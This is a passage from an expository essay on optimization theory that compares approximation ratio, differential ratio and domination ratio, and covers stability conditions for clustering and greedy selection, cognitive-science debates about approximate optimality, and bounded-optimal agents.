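One drawback is that we have to know the worst value, which can be as hard to compute as the best. For the shortest tour through a set of cities, the worst solution is the longest tour, which is also NP-hard to find. *From Circuits to Hardware* (2026), a benchmark study of quantum optimization, uses this kind of measure for a problem that minimizes total deviation. The researchers had to compute both the smallest and the largest deviation exactly for each of eight instances. In one instance the smallest was 1 and the largest 5,154. A solution with a deviation of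 516 would score 0.90, even though that is 516 times the minimum.

The score also depends on options that nobody would choose. If we add a plan that would cause 700 deaths to the vaccination agency's list, the score of the plan that saves 60 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The same effect can make a guarantee look better than it is. In graph coloring, the task is to use as few colors as possible so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. The worst solution gives every vertex its own color. Ausiello and Paschos cite a fast algorithm that guarantees a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.80. For a graph with 1,000 vertices that needs only three colors, a coloring with 199 colors satisfies this guarantee.

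Hassin and Khuller (2001), in *z-Approximations*, measure the shortfall instead. An algorithm is an *α z-approximation* if it runs in polynomial time and its solution always satisfies

|found − best| ≤ α × |worst − best|.

The smallest α that works for a given solution is 1 − δ, so this measure has the same advantages and disadvantages as the differential ratio. For the travelling salesman problem, there are algorithms with α = 1/2 when distances can depend on the direction of travel, and α = 1/3 when they can't. Neither requires that going directly between two cities be no longer than going through a third. Without that condition, no fast algorithm guarantees any constant factor on the ordinary ratio unless P = NP.

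Ausiello and Paschos describe another version for maximization, which replaces the worst value with an easily computed number below it. This avoids the hard computation but inflates the scores. *Optimisation-Free Recursive QAOA for the Binary Paint Shop Problem* (2025) allows the average value of random solutions instead, so that a score of 0 means no better than guessing. The coin flips that satisfy 7/8 of the clauses in a formula score 0 on this scale, even though no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher ordinary ratio unless P = NP. Guaranteeing any positive constant score is just as hard, because it would also guarantee an ordinary ratio above 7/8. *Assessment of approximate algorithms* (1986) warns that even a plausible reference value can lead to disputable conclusions.

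Changing the reference value adds no information about the choices. In the coverage problem where greedy chose B1 and B2, the worst pair covers 10 items, so greedy's differential ratio is (14 − 10)/(16 − 10), or about 0.67. If choosing no sets is also allowed, the worst value falls to 0 and the differential ratio becomes 0.875. In both cases, greedy's pair has no set in common with the optimum.

### Counting the better solutions

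Even with the worst and best values fixed, a score of 0.9 can be rare or common. *Solving General QUBOs with Warm-Start QAOA via a Reduction to Max-Cut* (2025) computed this kind of score for random solutions to several problems. The scores were spread symmetrically for one type of problem but had a long tail of low values for others, including the travelling salesman problem. To tell how unusual a solution is, we have to count how many solutions are better or worse.

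The *domination ratio* of a solution is the fraction of feasible solutions, including itself, that are no better than it. An algorithm's domination ratio is the lowest fraction it achieves on any instance of a given size. Gutin and colleagues give an example with five cities and twelve possible tours, whose lengths are 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14. Eight of the twelve tours are no better than the tour of length 7, so that tour's domination ratio is 8/12. The table shows how changing some of the lengths affects three measures.

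| Change to the tour lengths | Ordinary ratio | Differential ratio | Domination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Add 10 to every length | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Square every length | 3.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Lengthen the two worst tours to 104 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Shorten the best tour to 1 | 7.00 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The domination ratio depends only on the order of the solutions, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. It is also the same for vertex cover and independent set, and Gutin and colleagues show that both are hard by this measure unless P = NP. But the ratio doesn't measure how much better the better solutions are. *Combinatorial Dominance Guarantees for Heuristic Algorithms* (Berend, Skiena and Twitto, 2007) makes this point with a change like the one in the last row, where the optimum improves and the rank of the solution stays the same.

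An algorithm can have a guaranteed ratio and still return a solution that ranks poorly among all possible solutions. In *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms and Problems*, Gutin and Yeo recount that doubling the shortest connecting network can produce the single worst tour, despite the method's guaranteed factor of 2. They also describe a method that builds a tour by inserting each new city where it adds the least length. With n cities, its tour is at least as good as (n − 2)! of the (n − 1)! possible tours, or one in nine for ten cities. This holds even if distances depend on direction and detours can be shorter than direct legs. Gutin and Yeo recommend finding bounds on both ratio and rank where possible.

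A solution can rank high and still have many better ones above it. If ten sensors are to be placed among 100 sites, a selection that barely makes the top 1 percent has about 170 billion selections above it. (Quantilizers, agents that sample from the top-ranked fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, also work by rank.) The domination ratio can also be too harsh when there are few solutions. An algorithm that always finds one of the two best solutions has a ratio of at most 2/3 if it misses the unique best in a problem with only three solutions.

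A solution's rank also depends on which solutions are counted. Berend and colleagues count infeasible solutions as worse than every feasible one, and on that basis they find that the pair-canceling algorithm has an excellent guarantee. Suppose the 1,000 meeting requests consist of 500 clashing pairs with no other clashes. Canceling everything is the worst of the 3^500 feasible solutions. But most of the 2^1000 possible sets of requests leave some clash unresolved and so rank below it. Fewer than one set in 10^62 is better than canceling everything.

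A solution's rank doesn't measure its similarity to the optimum, whichever solutions we count. In the coverage problem, greedy's pair contains neither optimal set, but its domination ratio of 5/6 is higher than that of any pair with exactly one. In the water utility example, the pairs B, D and C, D have the same ordinary, differential and domination ratios, although only B, D shares a site with the optimum.

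## When does a near-optimal value force a near-optimal solution?

We can infer something about an agent's choices from a near-optimal value only if every solution that differs greatly from the optimal one is clearly worse. The shape of some objectives guarantees this, but for others we have to assume it.

### Objectives with a curved peak

Suppose a thermostat controls one room, and the comfort score is 1 − ½(x − 20)², where x is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The best setting is 20 degrees, which scores 1. Any setting that scores at least 0.995 must be within 0.1 degrees of 20 degrees, because ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

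The same reasoning works with many variables at once if the objective f is *μ-strongly concave*, which means that it curves downward by at least μ in every direction. If x* is the best point in a convex feasible region (one that contains every mixture of its points), then every other feasible point x satisfies

f(x) ≤ f(x*) − (μ/2)‖x − x*‖².

A solution whose value is ε below the optimum is therefore close to it:

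‖x − x*‖ ≤ √(2ε/μ).

With μ = 1 and a gap of 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1. This bound scales with the square root of the gap, so a small gap allows a much larger distance. Reducing the gap a hundredfold, to 0.00005, reduces the bound only tenfold, to 0.01.

Unlike an approximation ratio, this bound doesn't depend on where the objective's zero is. Adding a constant changes neither ε nor μ, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same number. But the zero does matter if we calculate ε from a ratio. For the thermostat, a guarantee of 63.2 percent allows a gap of 0.368 in comfort score, which allows the temperature to be off by up to 0.86 degrees. If we add 100 to every comfort score, the same guarantee allows it to be off by up to 8.6 degrees.

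Torrico and colleagues describe a more general condition from continuous optimization, called *sharpness*, under which a solution's distance from the optimum is at most c × ε^θ, where ε is the gap in value and c and θ are constants. Strong concavity gives θ = 1/2. A linear objective with a single best corner has θ = 1, so the bound shrinks in proportion to the gap, but c can be very large, as in the linear European power models.

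### Random tours and pairings

A tour either includes a link between two cities or it doesn't, so we can't measure the curvature of its length directly. As a substitute, Aldous and Percus (2003), in *Scaling and Universality in Continuous Length Combinatorial Optimization*, scattered n random points and asked how much extra length a solution must have if a fraction δ of its links differ from the optimal ones. For small δ, this minimum extra length grows like δ² for the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. It apparently grows like δ³ for the travelling salesman problem and for minimum matching, which pairs up the points with the least total length.

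The exponent of 2 comes from counting the swaps that add little length. If we add a link to the shortest network, we create a loop, and we complete the swap by removing the longest other link in that loop. The number of swaps that each add less than a small length β is proportional to β, and on average each adds about β/2. Making all of them changes a fraction of the links proportional to β and adds a length proportional to β². Aldous, Bordenave and Lelarge (2006) turned this argument into a proof for random points and for grids with random link lengths in *Near-Minimal Spanning Trees*.

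With an exponent of 3, large changes to the optimal solution can add even less to its length. Aldous and Percus simulated matching in a simplified model where the distances between points are independent random numbers. Their figures imply that a pairing can replace 11 percent of the optimal pairs while adding about 0.2 percent to the total length, 24 percent while adding about 2 percent, and 34 percent while adding about 5 percent. These are the smallest increases that allow such changes, so a pairing within 2 percent of the minimum length must still keep about three quarters of the optimal pairs.

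For tours, Aldous and colleagues found exact solutions to 100 random 512-city instances in each of two, three and four dimensions, and measured exponents between 2.94 and 3.24. They call the evidence for an exponent of 3 fairly strong but not rigorous.

These exponents describe problems in which a solution's differences from the optimum vanish as its value approaches the optimal value. Not every problem has this property. Aldous and Percus note that on a large street grid with random travel times, where a driver may go only north or east, some routes take almost exactly as long as the fastest one but share almost no streets with it. In *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations*, Chatterjee and Ray (2024) review which problems are of each kind. Researchers have proved that near-optimal solutions must be close to the optimum for random spanning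 trees and for random assignment (matching workers to jobs with random costs). This is a conjecture for the travelling salesman problem in the plane. Several models of disordered magnets, by contrast, have many very different solutions with almost the same value.

Chatterjee and Ray's own theorem concerns a much narrower range of values. For n random cities in a square, it covers tours that are longer than the shortest tour by about 1/n of its length, roughly the effect of moving one city. With high probability, all of these tours lie close to one of a limited number of tours, and that number doesn't grow with n. For a million cities, the allowed excess is about one part in a million, so even a guarantee of 1.01 is far too loose for the theorem to apply.

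### Clustering when a good score implies a good match

An objective is often only a stand-in for what people want. Biologists who sort proteins by function might represent each protein as a point, with similar sequences close together, and solve the *k-median* problem, which means choosing k centers that minimize the sum of the distances from each point to its nearest center. They minimize this sum only because they hope the resulting groups will match the proteins' true functions, which they don't know. We call the correct grouping the *target*.

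In *Clustering under Approximation Stability*, Balcan, Blum and Gupta (2013) asked what we can do when a near-optimal objective value does imply a clustering close to the target. They call an instance *(c, ε)-approximation-stable* if every clustering whose objective value is at most c times the minimum is ε-close to the target. Two clusterings are ε-close if, after matching their group labels as well as possible, we can turn one into the other by moving less than a fraction ε of the points. The optimal clustering doesn't have to be the target, but it must be ε-close to it.

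If a fast algorithm guarantees a ratio of c, we can simply run it, so the more interesting case is when no such algorithm exists. In *Why Do We Want a Good Ratio Anyway?*, Blum (2011) gives the best ratio then known for k-median as just over 3, and notes that guaranteeing a ratio below 1 + 1/e, about 1.37, is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can reliably find a clustering within a factor of 1.1, so an assumption about such clusterings seems useless.

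Balcan and colleagues proved that if an instance is (1 + α, ε)-approximation-stable, a fast algorithm can find a clustering whose error is at most a constant times (ε + ε/α). If each target cluster also contains at least (4 + 15/α)εn + 2 of the n points, the error is below ε, the same bound that a (1 + α)-approximation would give.

In the argument for large clusters, let w be the average distance from a point to its center in the optimal clustering, so the minimum total distance for all n points is nw.

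1. Call a point ambiguous if its second-closest center is less than αw/ε further away than its own center. If there were εn ambiguous points, moving them all to their second choice would add less than εn × αw/ε = αnw to the cost. The new clustering would still be within a factor of 1 + α of the minimum, but it would be too far from the target. So there are fewer than εn ambiguous points.
2. Let d = αw/(5ε). Since the average distance is w, at most 5εn/α points can be d or more from their own center.
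3. All the remaining points are within d of their own center and at least 5d further from any other. Two of these good points are less than 2d apart if they belong to the same cluster and more than 4d apart if they don't.
4. The algorithm links every pair of points less than 2d apart. Good points from the same cluster are all linked, while good points from different clusters don't even have a neighbor in common. The algorithm then keeps together only pairs that share many neighbors, which separates the clusters.
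5. Finally, it moves each point to the group with the smallest median distance from it. This assigns every point except the ambiguous ones as the optimal clustering does.

The algorithm doesn't need to know w, because it can try one distance threshold after another until the groups are large enough.

These steps also show how strong the assumption is, since it requires the clusters to be very clearly separated. Suppose there are 10,000 points, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. For all but at most nine points, the second-closest center must be farther away than the closest by at least 100 times the average distance w. The size condition requires at least 1,542 points in each cluster, so there can be at most six clusters. In general, the size condition with k clusters implies that α/ε is greater than 15k, so nearly every point must be closer to its own center than to any other by more than 15k times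 the average distance.

The algorithm avoids the NP-hardness result because it is designed to find the right clusters, not to minimize the sum. Balcan and colleagues show that finding a (1 + α)-approximation is just as hard on approximation-stable instances as on others. A few points in the wrong clusters barely affect the error, but they can add a lot to the sum if they are far from those clusters. So a solution can be close to the target without having a near-optimal value. The hardness proof relies on small clusters, and when all clusters are large, the algorithm also achieves the (1 + α) ratio.

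The stability assumption has to cover the ratio that the algorithm guarantees. For any two factors c₁ < c₂, Balcan and colleagues construct instances that are (c₁, ε)-approximation-stable but have a clustering within factor c₂ of the optimum that gets 49 percent of the points wrong. Assuming stability for factor 1.10 can therefore be useless for an algorithm that guarantees 1.11. Assuming only that the optimum is close to the target isn't enough either, because finding a clustering with error proportional to ε is still NP-hard under that assumption.

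Blum states the condition for any kind of solution and any measure of distance. He suggests applying it to reconstructing evolutionary trees, and reports work on games where every approximate equilibrium is close to a true one. The same condition makes sense for an objective a system has learned from data. Blum concludes that if the condition doesn't hold, we should look for other properties that a solution needs besides a near-optimal value.

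### Testing the idea on proteins

*Clustering Protein Sequences Given the Approximation Stability of the Min-Sum Objective Function* (Voevodski, Balcan and colleagues, 2011) tests an algorithm designed for such instances. The min-sum objective is the sum of the distances between all pairs of points in the same cluster. To save time, the algorithm compares only a few randomly chosen proteins with the whole database, 30 for each cluster it has to find. The paper compares the resulting clusters with manual classifications, so it measures their distance to the target directly.

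They built ten data sets from Pfam, a database of protein families, each with eight families of 1,000 to 10,000 proteins. The algorithm was more accurate than a version of k-means, a standard clustering method, on all ten. On most of them, it was no more accurate than an earlier algorithm the same group designed for k-median. On ten smaller data sets from another database, SCOP, it performed about as well as spectral clustering, the strongest known method for those data. Spectral clustering needs the distances between all pairs of proteins.

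Approximation stability for this objective implies that larger clusters are more compact, so that each cluster's size multiplied by its diameter is about the same. Voevodski and colleagues found that the Pfam clusters instead had roughly equal diameters, and that in SCOP the product usually varied. The algorithm therefore worked well on data that didn't quite fit the theory, so its success isn't evidence that near-optimal clusterings of proteins are always close to the truth.

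### Letting the rivals improve

We can also measure how clearly an optimum stands out by how much other solutions would have to improve to match it. Suppose each item has a weight, and a solution's value is the sum of its items' weights. Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial called an instance *γ-stable* if the optimum remains the only optimum whenever we multiply each weight by its own factor between 1 and γ. *Stability and Recovery for Independence Systems* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Vondrak, 2017) extended the definition to submodular functions.

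We start with a stronger assumption, that the optimum remains the only optimum if we multiply the value of any single solution by α and leave the others unchanged. This directly implies that every other solution is worth less than 1/α of the optimum. The near-optimal set therefore has only one member, and an algorithm that guarantees 1/α of the optimal value must return it.

Ordinary γ-stability is weaker. If we choose 100 items from 100 worth 1 and 100 worth 0.01, the optimum is 99-stable, but replacing one item still gives more than 99 percent of its value. A good ratio doesn't force an algorithm to return exactly this optimum, but it does limit how much can be missing. Suppose the algorithm returns a selection S with ratio r. If we multiply the weight of every item in S that is not in the optimum by γ, the optimum still wins. The optimal items missing from S must therefore be worth more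 than γ times the items that S has instead. Subtracting one from the other gives

value of the missing optimal items < (1 − r)/(1 − 1/γ) × OPT.

If the optimum is 2-stable and S achieves 90 percent of its value, the optimal items missing from S make up less than 20 percent of that value. If S achieves only 50 percent, the bound is 100 percent and rules out nothing. With ten items worth 1 and ten worth 0.99, the optimum stays optimal only under increases of up to about 1 percent, which is why a 99 percent guarantee ruled out no selection.

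For some problems, ordinary stability is enough for exact recovery. One example is the *k-center* problem, such as placing k fire stations so that the longest distance from any house to its nearest station is as short as possible. *Clustering under Local Stability* (Balcan and White, 2017) shows that any algorithm with a ratio of 2 finds the optimal clusters if the instance is 2-stable. Suppose the longest distance is 10 km in the best plan and 20 km in the algorithm's plan. If we double every distance below 20 km, capping the results at 20 km, the longest distance in the algorithm's plan is still 20 km. Every plan originally left some house at least 10 km from its nearest station, so every plan now leaves one at least 20 km away, and the algorithm's plan is now optimal. Because the instance is 2-stable, the optimal clusters can't have changed, so the algorithm must have found them.

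### When greedy finds the stable optimum

Greedy can recover a stable optimum even when its ratio alone wouldn't guarantee this, because we know how it chooses items. Suppose that whenever greedy can take an item, we can also add that item to any feasible solution containing everything greedy has taken so far, by removing at most p of the solution's other items. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove that greedy then finds every p-stable optimum when a solution's value is the sum of its items' weights. To see why, let e be the first item greedy takes that is not in the optimum. We can add e to the optimum by removing at most p items, all of which greedy could have taken instead. Greedy takes the heaviest item available, so each removed item weighs at most as much as e, and together they weigh at most p times as much. If we multiply the weight of e by p, the altered solution is therefore at least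 as good as the optimum, which contradicts p-stability.

The theorem needs stability up to the full factor of p, as a small example shows. Suppose four people stand in a row, and we want to pair neighbors to maximize the pairs' total value. The two outer pairs are worth 1 each and the middle pair is worth 1.01. Greedy takes the middle pair, which leaves the people at the ends without partners. It achieves just over half of the optimal value with none of the optimal pairs. Here p is 2, since a new pair can break up at most two old ones, and the optimum is stable up to a factor of about 1.98, just below the required 2.

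The theorem also depends on the kind of constraint. Chatziafratis and colleagues give a knapsack example in which greedy has a good ratio and is supposed to miss an extremely stable optimum. The knapsack holds a total size of 101, and there are three kinds of items:

| Items | Value of each | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 large | 2 | 1 |
| 100 small | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 special | 1.01 | 1 |

The optimum takes all the large and small items, for a value of 300. Greedy takes the large items and then the special one, which fills the knapsack at a value of 201.01. Chatziafratis and colleagues compare only these two selections and conclude that the special item would have to become about 99 times as valuable to change the optimum. But we could instead replace one large item in the optimum with the special item, for a value of 299.01. Doubling the special item's value would make this selection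 beat the optimum, so the example is not even 2-stable.

We can repair it with a constraint that the same paper uses elsewhere. We ignore the sizes and suppose that all 200 ordinary items fit together, but that the special item leaves room for only 100 of them. Greedy makes the same choices as before. Any selection with the special item now lacks at least 100 ordinary items, so the optimum is 99-stable. Greedy always achieves at least half of the optimal value under this constraint, and here it achieves 67 percent, but it still misses half of the optimal items.

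For submodular functions, Chatziafratis and colleagues allow changes to the objective that meet three conditions:

- The new function must also be monotone and submodular.
- No selection's value may fall, or rise by more than a factor γ.
- The gain from adding an item may not fall, and may rise by at most γ − 1 times what the item is worth alone.

Without the third condition, every algorithm with a ratio of 1/α would recover every α-stable optimum, by the same one-line argument as before. Under all three conditions, the greedy algorithm recovers every (p + 1)-stable optimum. If the only constraint is a limit of k items, p is 1, so this guarantee requires the optimum to be 2-stable.

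### Why sharpness improves the ratio but doesn't fix the choices

Torrico and colleagues adapt sharpness to submodular functions. Let S be any selection of at most k items that lacks m of the optimal ones. A function is (c, θ)-sharp, with c ≥ 1 and θ between 0 and 1, if for every such S

sum of the gains from adding each missing optimal item to S ≥ (m/(kc))^(1/θ) × OPT.

Torrico and colleagues prove that, under sharpness with parameters c and θ, greedy achieves a ratio of at least 1 − (1 − θ/c)^(1/θ). With c = 1, this bound rises from the usual 0.632 near θ = 0 to 0.75 at θ = 1/2 and 1 at θ = 1. Running greedy doesn't require knowing c or θ. In experiments on movie recommendation, clustering and other tasks, they found that sharpness explained greedy's performance better than curvature or stability did.

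The condition can hold even when many selections are optimal, although Torrico and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the optimal set is unique and that very different selections are worth much less. Suppose we choose 10 items from 100, and each item is worth 1. A selection that lacks m optimal items would gain m from adding them, and the optimum is worth 10, so the condition holds with c = θ = 1. The theorem correctly implies that greedy finds an optimal selection, but all 17 trillion selections of 10 items are optimal. Torrico and colleagues themselves discuss a similar function, whose value is |S| up to a maximum of k + 1, for which every set of k items is optimal and c = θ = 1.

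The problem is that the condition measures what S would gain by adding the missing items while keeping all its own, even though the limit of k items would force it to drop some. The proof of greedy's 63 percent guarantee showed that these gains add up to at least the gap between S and the optimum. But their sum can be large even when the gap is zero, as it is here.

To limit the choices, we would need the gap itself on the left side of the inequality, as in the continuous version. A selection with ratio r could then miss at most a fraction c(1 − r)^θ of the optimal items. With c = θ = 1, an agent with a 63 percent guarantee would have to make at least 63 percent of the optimal choices. This stronger condition holds, for example, if k items are worth 1 each and the rest are worth 0.

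### How would we know that an instance is stable?

Balcan and White observe that we can't efficiently verify any of the common stability assumptions for clustering. In *Clustering with or without the approximation*, Schalekamp, Yu and van Zuylen (2013) proved that checking approximation stability is NP-hard even for given values of α and ε. The definition also refers to an unknown target, so a biologist would have to know something about the true protein functions to judge whether the assumption holds. Sharpness has a similar problem, since computing c and θ generally requires knowing the optimal selection.

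In practice, these conditions are therefore assumptions about the world. Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, present them as properties we might expect or want instances to have. If even a small part of the data is unstable, some algorithms designed for stable data can return arbitrarily bad solutions. Balcan and White therefore define stability for one cluster at a time. They show that a standard local search for k-median, which swaps centers as long as doing so lowers the k-median objective, finds every cluster that is stable to a factor slightly above 3. It also keeps its usual worst-case ratio on the rest of the data.

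Another objection is that a condition strong enough to determine the choices may also make the problem easy. Torrico and colleagues point this out for 2-stable instances whose only constraint is a limit of k items. We can solve these by taking the k items with the highest individual values, without considering how they overlap.

In a 2-stable instance, every optimal item is worth more alone than any item outside the optimum. Suppose instead that an item a outside the optimum is worth at least as much alone as some optimal item b. Under the definition with γ = 2, we can raise the value of every selection that contains a by the value of a alone. If we then replace b with a in the optimum, removing b loses at most b's value alone, and adding a gains at least a's value alone. The new selection is therefore at least as good as the optimum, which contradicts 2-stability.

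The water utility's instance fails this test because site C isn't in the optimal pair but covers as many junctions on its own as A or B.

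## Does calling an agent approximately optimal predict its choices?

Researchers often call people approximately optimal without checking whether the problem has any of these stability properties. They work out the best possible behavior, find that nobody could compute it, and conclude that people come close. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether this conclusion explains or predicts what people do.

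Suppose a juror has to decide which of eight claims to believe, four from the prosecution's story and four from the defense's. Within each story, every claim supports every other, which gives six links. Each prosecution claim contradicts one defense claim, which gives four more. Evidence that everyone accepts supports three of the prosecution's claims and two of the defense's. The juror satisfies a supporting link by accepting both ends or rejecting both, and a contradicting link by accepting exactly one end.

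According to the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, people choose their beliefs to satisfy as many such links as possible. Believing only the prosecution's story satisfies 19 of the 21 links, the maximum. Believing only the defense's story satisfies 18, or 95 percent of the maximum. The other 254 ways to accept or reject the eight claims satisfy at most 17. A juror who always achieves at least 90 percent of the maximum could therefore either convict or acquit, and two such jurors could disagree about all eight claims.

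Maximizing coherence is NP-hard, so for large networks nobody could do it quickly and reliably unless P = NP. Thagard and Verbeurgt pointed out that effective approximation algorithms exist. But in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue that such algorithms can't explain how people compute the optimum, because the algorithms compute something else.

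### Two theories of one juror

Cognitive scientists often follow David Marr in separating what a mind computes from how it computes it. Here, the "what" is a function that assigns a set of accepted claims to every network, and the "how" is a procedure that produces those sets. If the function is NP-hard and the procedure is a fast heuristic, their outputs must differ for some networks unless P = NP.

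Suppose the juror's network is one of those inputs and the heuristic settles on the defense's story. The theory that the juror maximizes coherence then predicts a conviction, while the heuristic predicts an acquittal. A verdict that confirms one counts against the other, so the two can't form a single explanation. A psychologist could resolve the conflict with a new theory that people compute whatever function the heuristic computes. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this as consistent, but it means giving up the claim that people maximize coherence.

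The psychologist could instead claim only that people satisfy at least 90 percent of the maximum number of links. This weaker theory fits the heuristic's output and still rules out 254 of the 256 possible sets of beliefs, but it doesn't predict the verdict.

### Could the errors be rare or irrelevant?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a heuristic conflicts with the theory wherever it errs, because the theory covers all inputs. In their view, the conflict remains even if, as defenders of heuristics often reply, the heuristic has given the right output on most or all of the inputs tried so far. Unless P = NP, the heuristic must also err on infinitely many inputs. If it erred on only finitely many, we could store the correct outputs for those inputs in a table, check the table first, and run the heuristic on everything else. This would solve an NP-hard problem quickly and exactly.

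So unless P = NP, a fast heuristic errs on infinitely many inputs, but those errors can still be rare. A heuristic that failed on one network in a billion at every size would fail infinitely often, and psychologists might never observe a failure.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if only the inputs people actually encounter count, the theory is about a restricted function, which the procedure computes exactly, so the psychologist no longer needs to appeal to approximation. Restricting the inputs can make a hard problem easy. For example, deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is NP-hard in general, but a fast exact method exists if no clause contains more than two variables. The psychologist still has to show that people's inputs are restricted in a way that makes the problem easy.

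The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suggests that the mind has a toolbox of heuristics, and each may work on different inputs. Unless P = NP, every fixed toolbox of fast heuristics still fails on some networks. If for every network at least one heuristic in the toolbox found the most coherent beliefs, we could run them all, count the satisfied links in each result, and keep the best. That would again be a fast exact method.

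The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend a looser claim, that people behave *as if* they calculated the optimum, much as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that unconscious computation faces the same limits as conscious computation. Evolution could have prepared some answers in advance, but not for an unlimited range of new situations. They accept "as if" in the sense that a person may compute a restricted function that matches the optimal one under normal conditions. In their version of the analogy, a bird flies well in ordinary winds but not in an exceptional storm. The optimum can then predict behavior under normal conditions, but we can't rely on it outside them.

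### Close in value or close in choices

It is sometimes impossible to guarantee that a heuristic's output will be close in value to the correct one. Many models of reasoning assume that people look for the most probable explanation of what they observe. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that finding this explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one with close to the highest probability. The problem becomes tractable if the network of causes and observations has a simple enough shape, but a psychologist has to defend that assumption about the world.

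If "close" refers to the choices themselves, we need a different kind of guarantee. In 2007, van Rooij, Hamilton and colleagues, in *Approximating Solution Structure*, proposed a framework for studying it. An algorithm A is a *structure approximation* if, for every instance x,

d(A(x), y) ≤ h(|x|) for some optimal solution y.

Here d is a distance between solutions, such as the Hamming distance, and h is a limit that may depend on the instance size |x|. If there are several optimal solutions, the output only has to be close to one of them.

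Neither kind of closeness implies the other. The juror who acquits achieves 95 percent of the optimal value while holding none of the optimal beliefs. Conversely, suppose a utility can install ten sensors. A sensor at the best site covers 991 junctions, and sensors at nine other sites cover one junction each, with no overlap. If the utility swaps the best site for one that covers no junctions, it still makes nine of the ten optimal choices but covers only 9 of 1,000 junctions.

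*Approximating solution structure of the Weighted Sentence Alignment problem* (Kolokolova and Nizamee, 2014) studies how to divide two sentences into phrases and match each phrase with its translation. A common objective multiplies the probabilities of all the matches. If nine of ten matches are optimal and the tenth has probability zero, the whole alignment scores zero. A reader might still find it useful, and might even prefer it to a high-probability alignment that matches most phrases differently.

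Structure approximation would answer the objection about closeness, but van Rooij and colleagues (2012) show that a strict version is intractable. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a set of beliefs that differed from a most coherent set on at most three claims. In a network of 100 claims, 166,751 sets of beliefs are within that distance of the output. We could check them all and keep the most coherent, which would be optimal. For any fixed number of allowed errors, the number of sets to check grows only polynomially with the number of claims, so this would be a fast exact method.

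The argument doesn't apply to an error limit that grows with the size of the problem, such as 1 percent of the claims. With 1,000 claims, this limit allows ten errors, and there are more than 10^23 ways to choose which ten claims to change.

### Why half the choices is often the limit

Sheldon and Young proved a much stronger limit. Unless P = NP, fast algorithms can't reliably do much better than guessing on problems that include satisfiability, vertex cover and finding a round trip that visits every vertex of a directed graph once.

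Suppose a formula has 100 variables and at least one satisfying assignment. Suppose also that a fast algorithm could always match some satisfying assignment on at least n/2 + √n of a formula's n variables.

1. Pick one variable, z, and add 10,000 new variables with clauses that force each of them to equal z. The formula now has 10,100 variables.
2. Run the algorithm. It must get at least 5,151 variables right.
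3. At most 100 of these are original variables, so at least 5,051 are copies of z. The copies all have the same correct value, so the value that the algorithm gives to most of them must be correct.
4. Give z that value, simplify the formula, and repeat with the next variable. After at most 100 rounds, we have a complete satisfying assignment.

This would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. With more copies, the same argument works even if the algorithm gets only n/2 + n^ε variables right, for any positive ε. For vertex cover, Sheldon and Young replace the copies with a long path attached to one vertex. Whether that vertex is in the cover determines which alternate vertices along the path are in the cover, so a majority vote along the path reveals whether the original vertex is included.

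The result is about unusual worst-case instances in which thousands of variables repeat one decision. It doesn't imply that a fast algorithm will get only half the choices right on a typical instance.

For some problems, even a useless answer can agree with a solution on at least half of the choices. Suppose we know that a graph has a vertex cover of a certain size. If that size is at most half the number of vertices, the empty set agrees with the cover on at least half of the vertices. Otherwise, the set of all vertices does. The empty set covers no edges, so this guarantee about choices doesn't guarantee anything about value.

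The share of choices that are right also depends on how we record the solution. Suppose we match the phrases of a 20-word sentence with the single words of a 10-word sentence. If we use a table with a cell for each pair of words, every alignment marks 20 of the 200 cells, so a blank table gets 90 percent of the cells right. We could instead record only where each phrase in the longer sentence ends, with one yes-or-no choice for each gap between words. Kolokolova and Nizamee show that getting noticeably more than half of these choices right is NP-hard, even if every match is either allowed or forbidden.

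Sheldon and Young call encodings *natural* if they list the choices directly, such as one bit per variable. Earlier researchers proved hardness with constructed encodings that stored the solution in an error-correcting code. Such a code allows us to recover the whole message even if almost half of the encoded bits are wrong, so an algorithm that got slightly more than half of them right would reveal the entire solution.

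For another constructed encoding, Sheldon and Young show that a fast algorithm can't guarantee getting even half the bits right. If an algorithm guaranteed slightly less than half, we could discard every candidate that disagreed with its output on more bits than the guarantee allowed, renumber the rest, and run the algorithm again. Each round would remove a small but significant share, until few enough candidates remained to check individually. The renumbering requires an encoding in which the bits have no fixed meaning, so the argument doesn't apply to ordinary lists of choices.

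### Starting from the machine

If we know which program an agent runs, we can predict its choices without comparing them with an unattainable optimum. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose a standard of rationality that applies to programs. A *perfectly rational* agent, by contrast, always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it knows. Perfect rationality ignores the time needed to find that action, so no real agent can achieve it in a complex environment. For example, a chess program might always choose the right move but take 10^50 times too long.

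An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Its individual actions may be far from the best ones. We evaluate the program over all the situations it may face, including any losses from its own delays.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, use this idea to explain human behavior. The researcher specifies a machine M with a set of possible programs, an environment, and a utility function U. The predicted program is

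P* = the program P on M that maximizes the expected value of U(h),

where h is the sequence of observations and actions that results when M runs P in the environment. The researcher does the optimization, so people don't have to be able to do it themselves. Learning, instruction or evolution may have led them to the program. The behavior to be explained plays no part in selecting the program, which makes this a prediction rather than a fit, although researchers may estimate some features of the machine from data.

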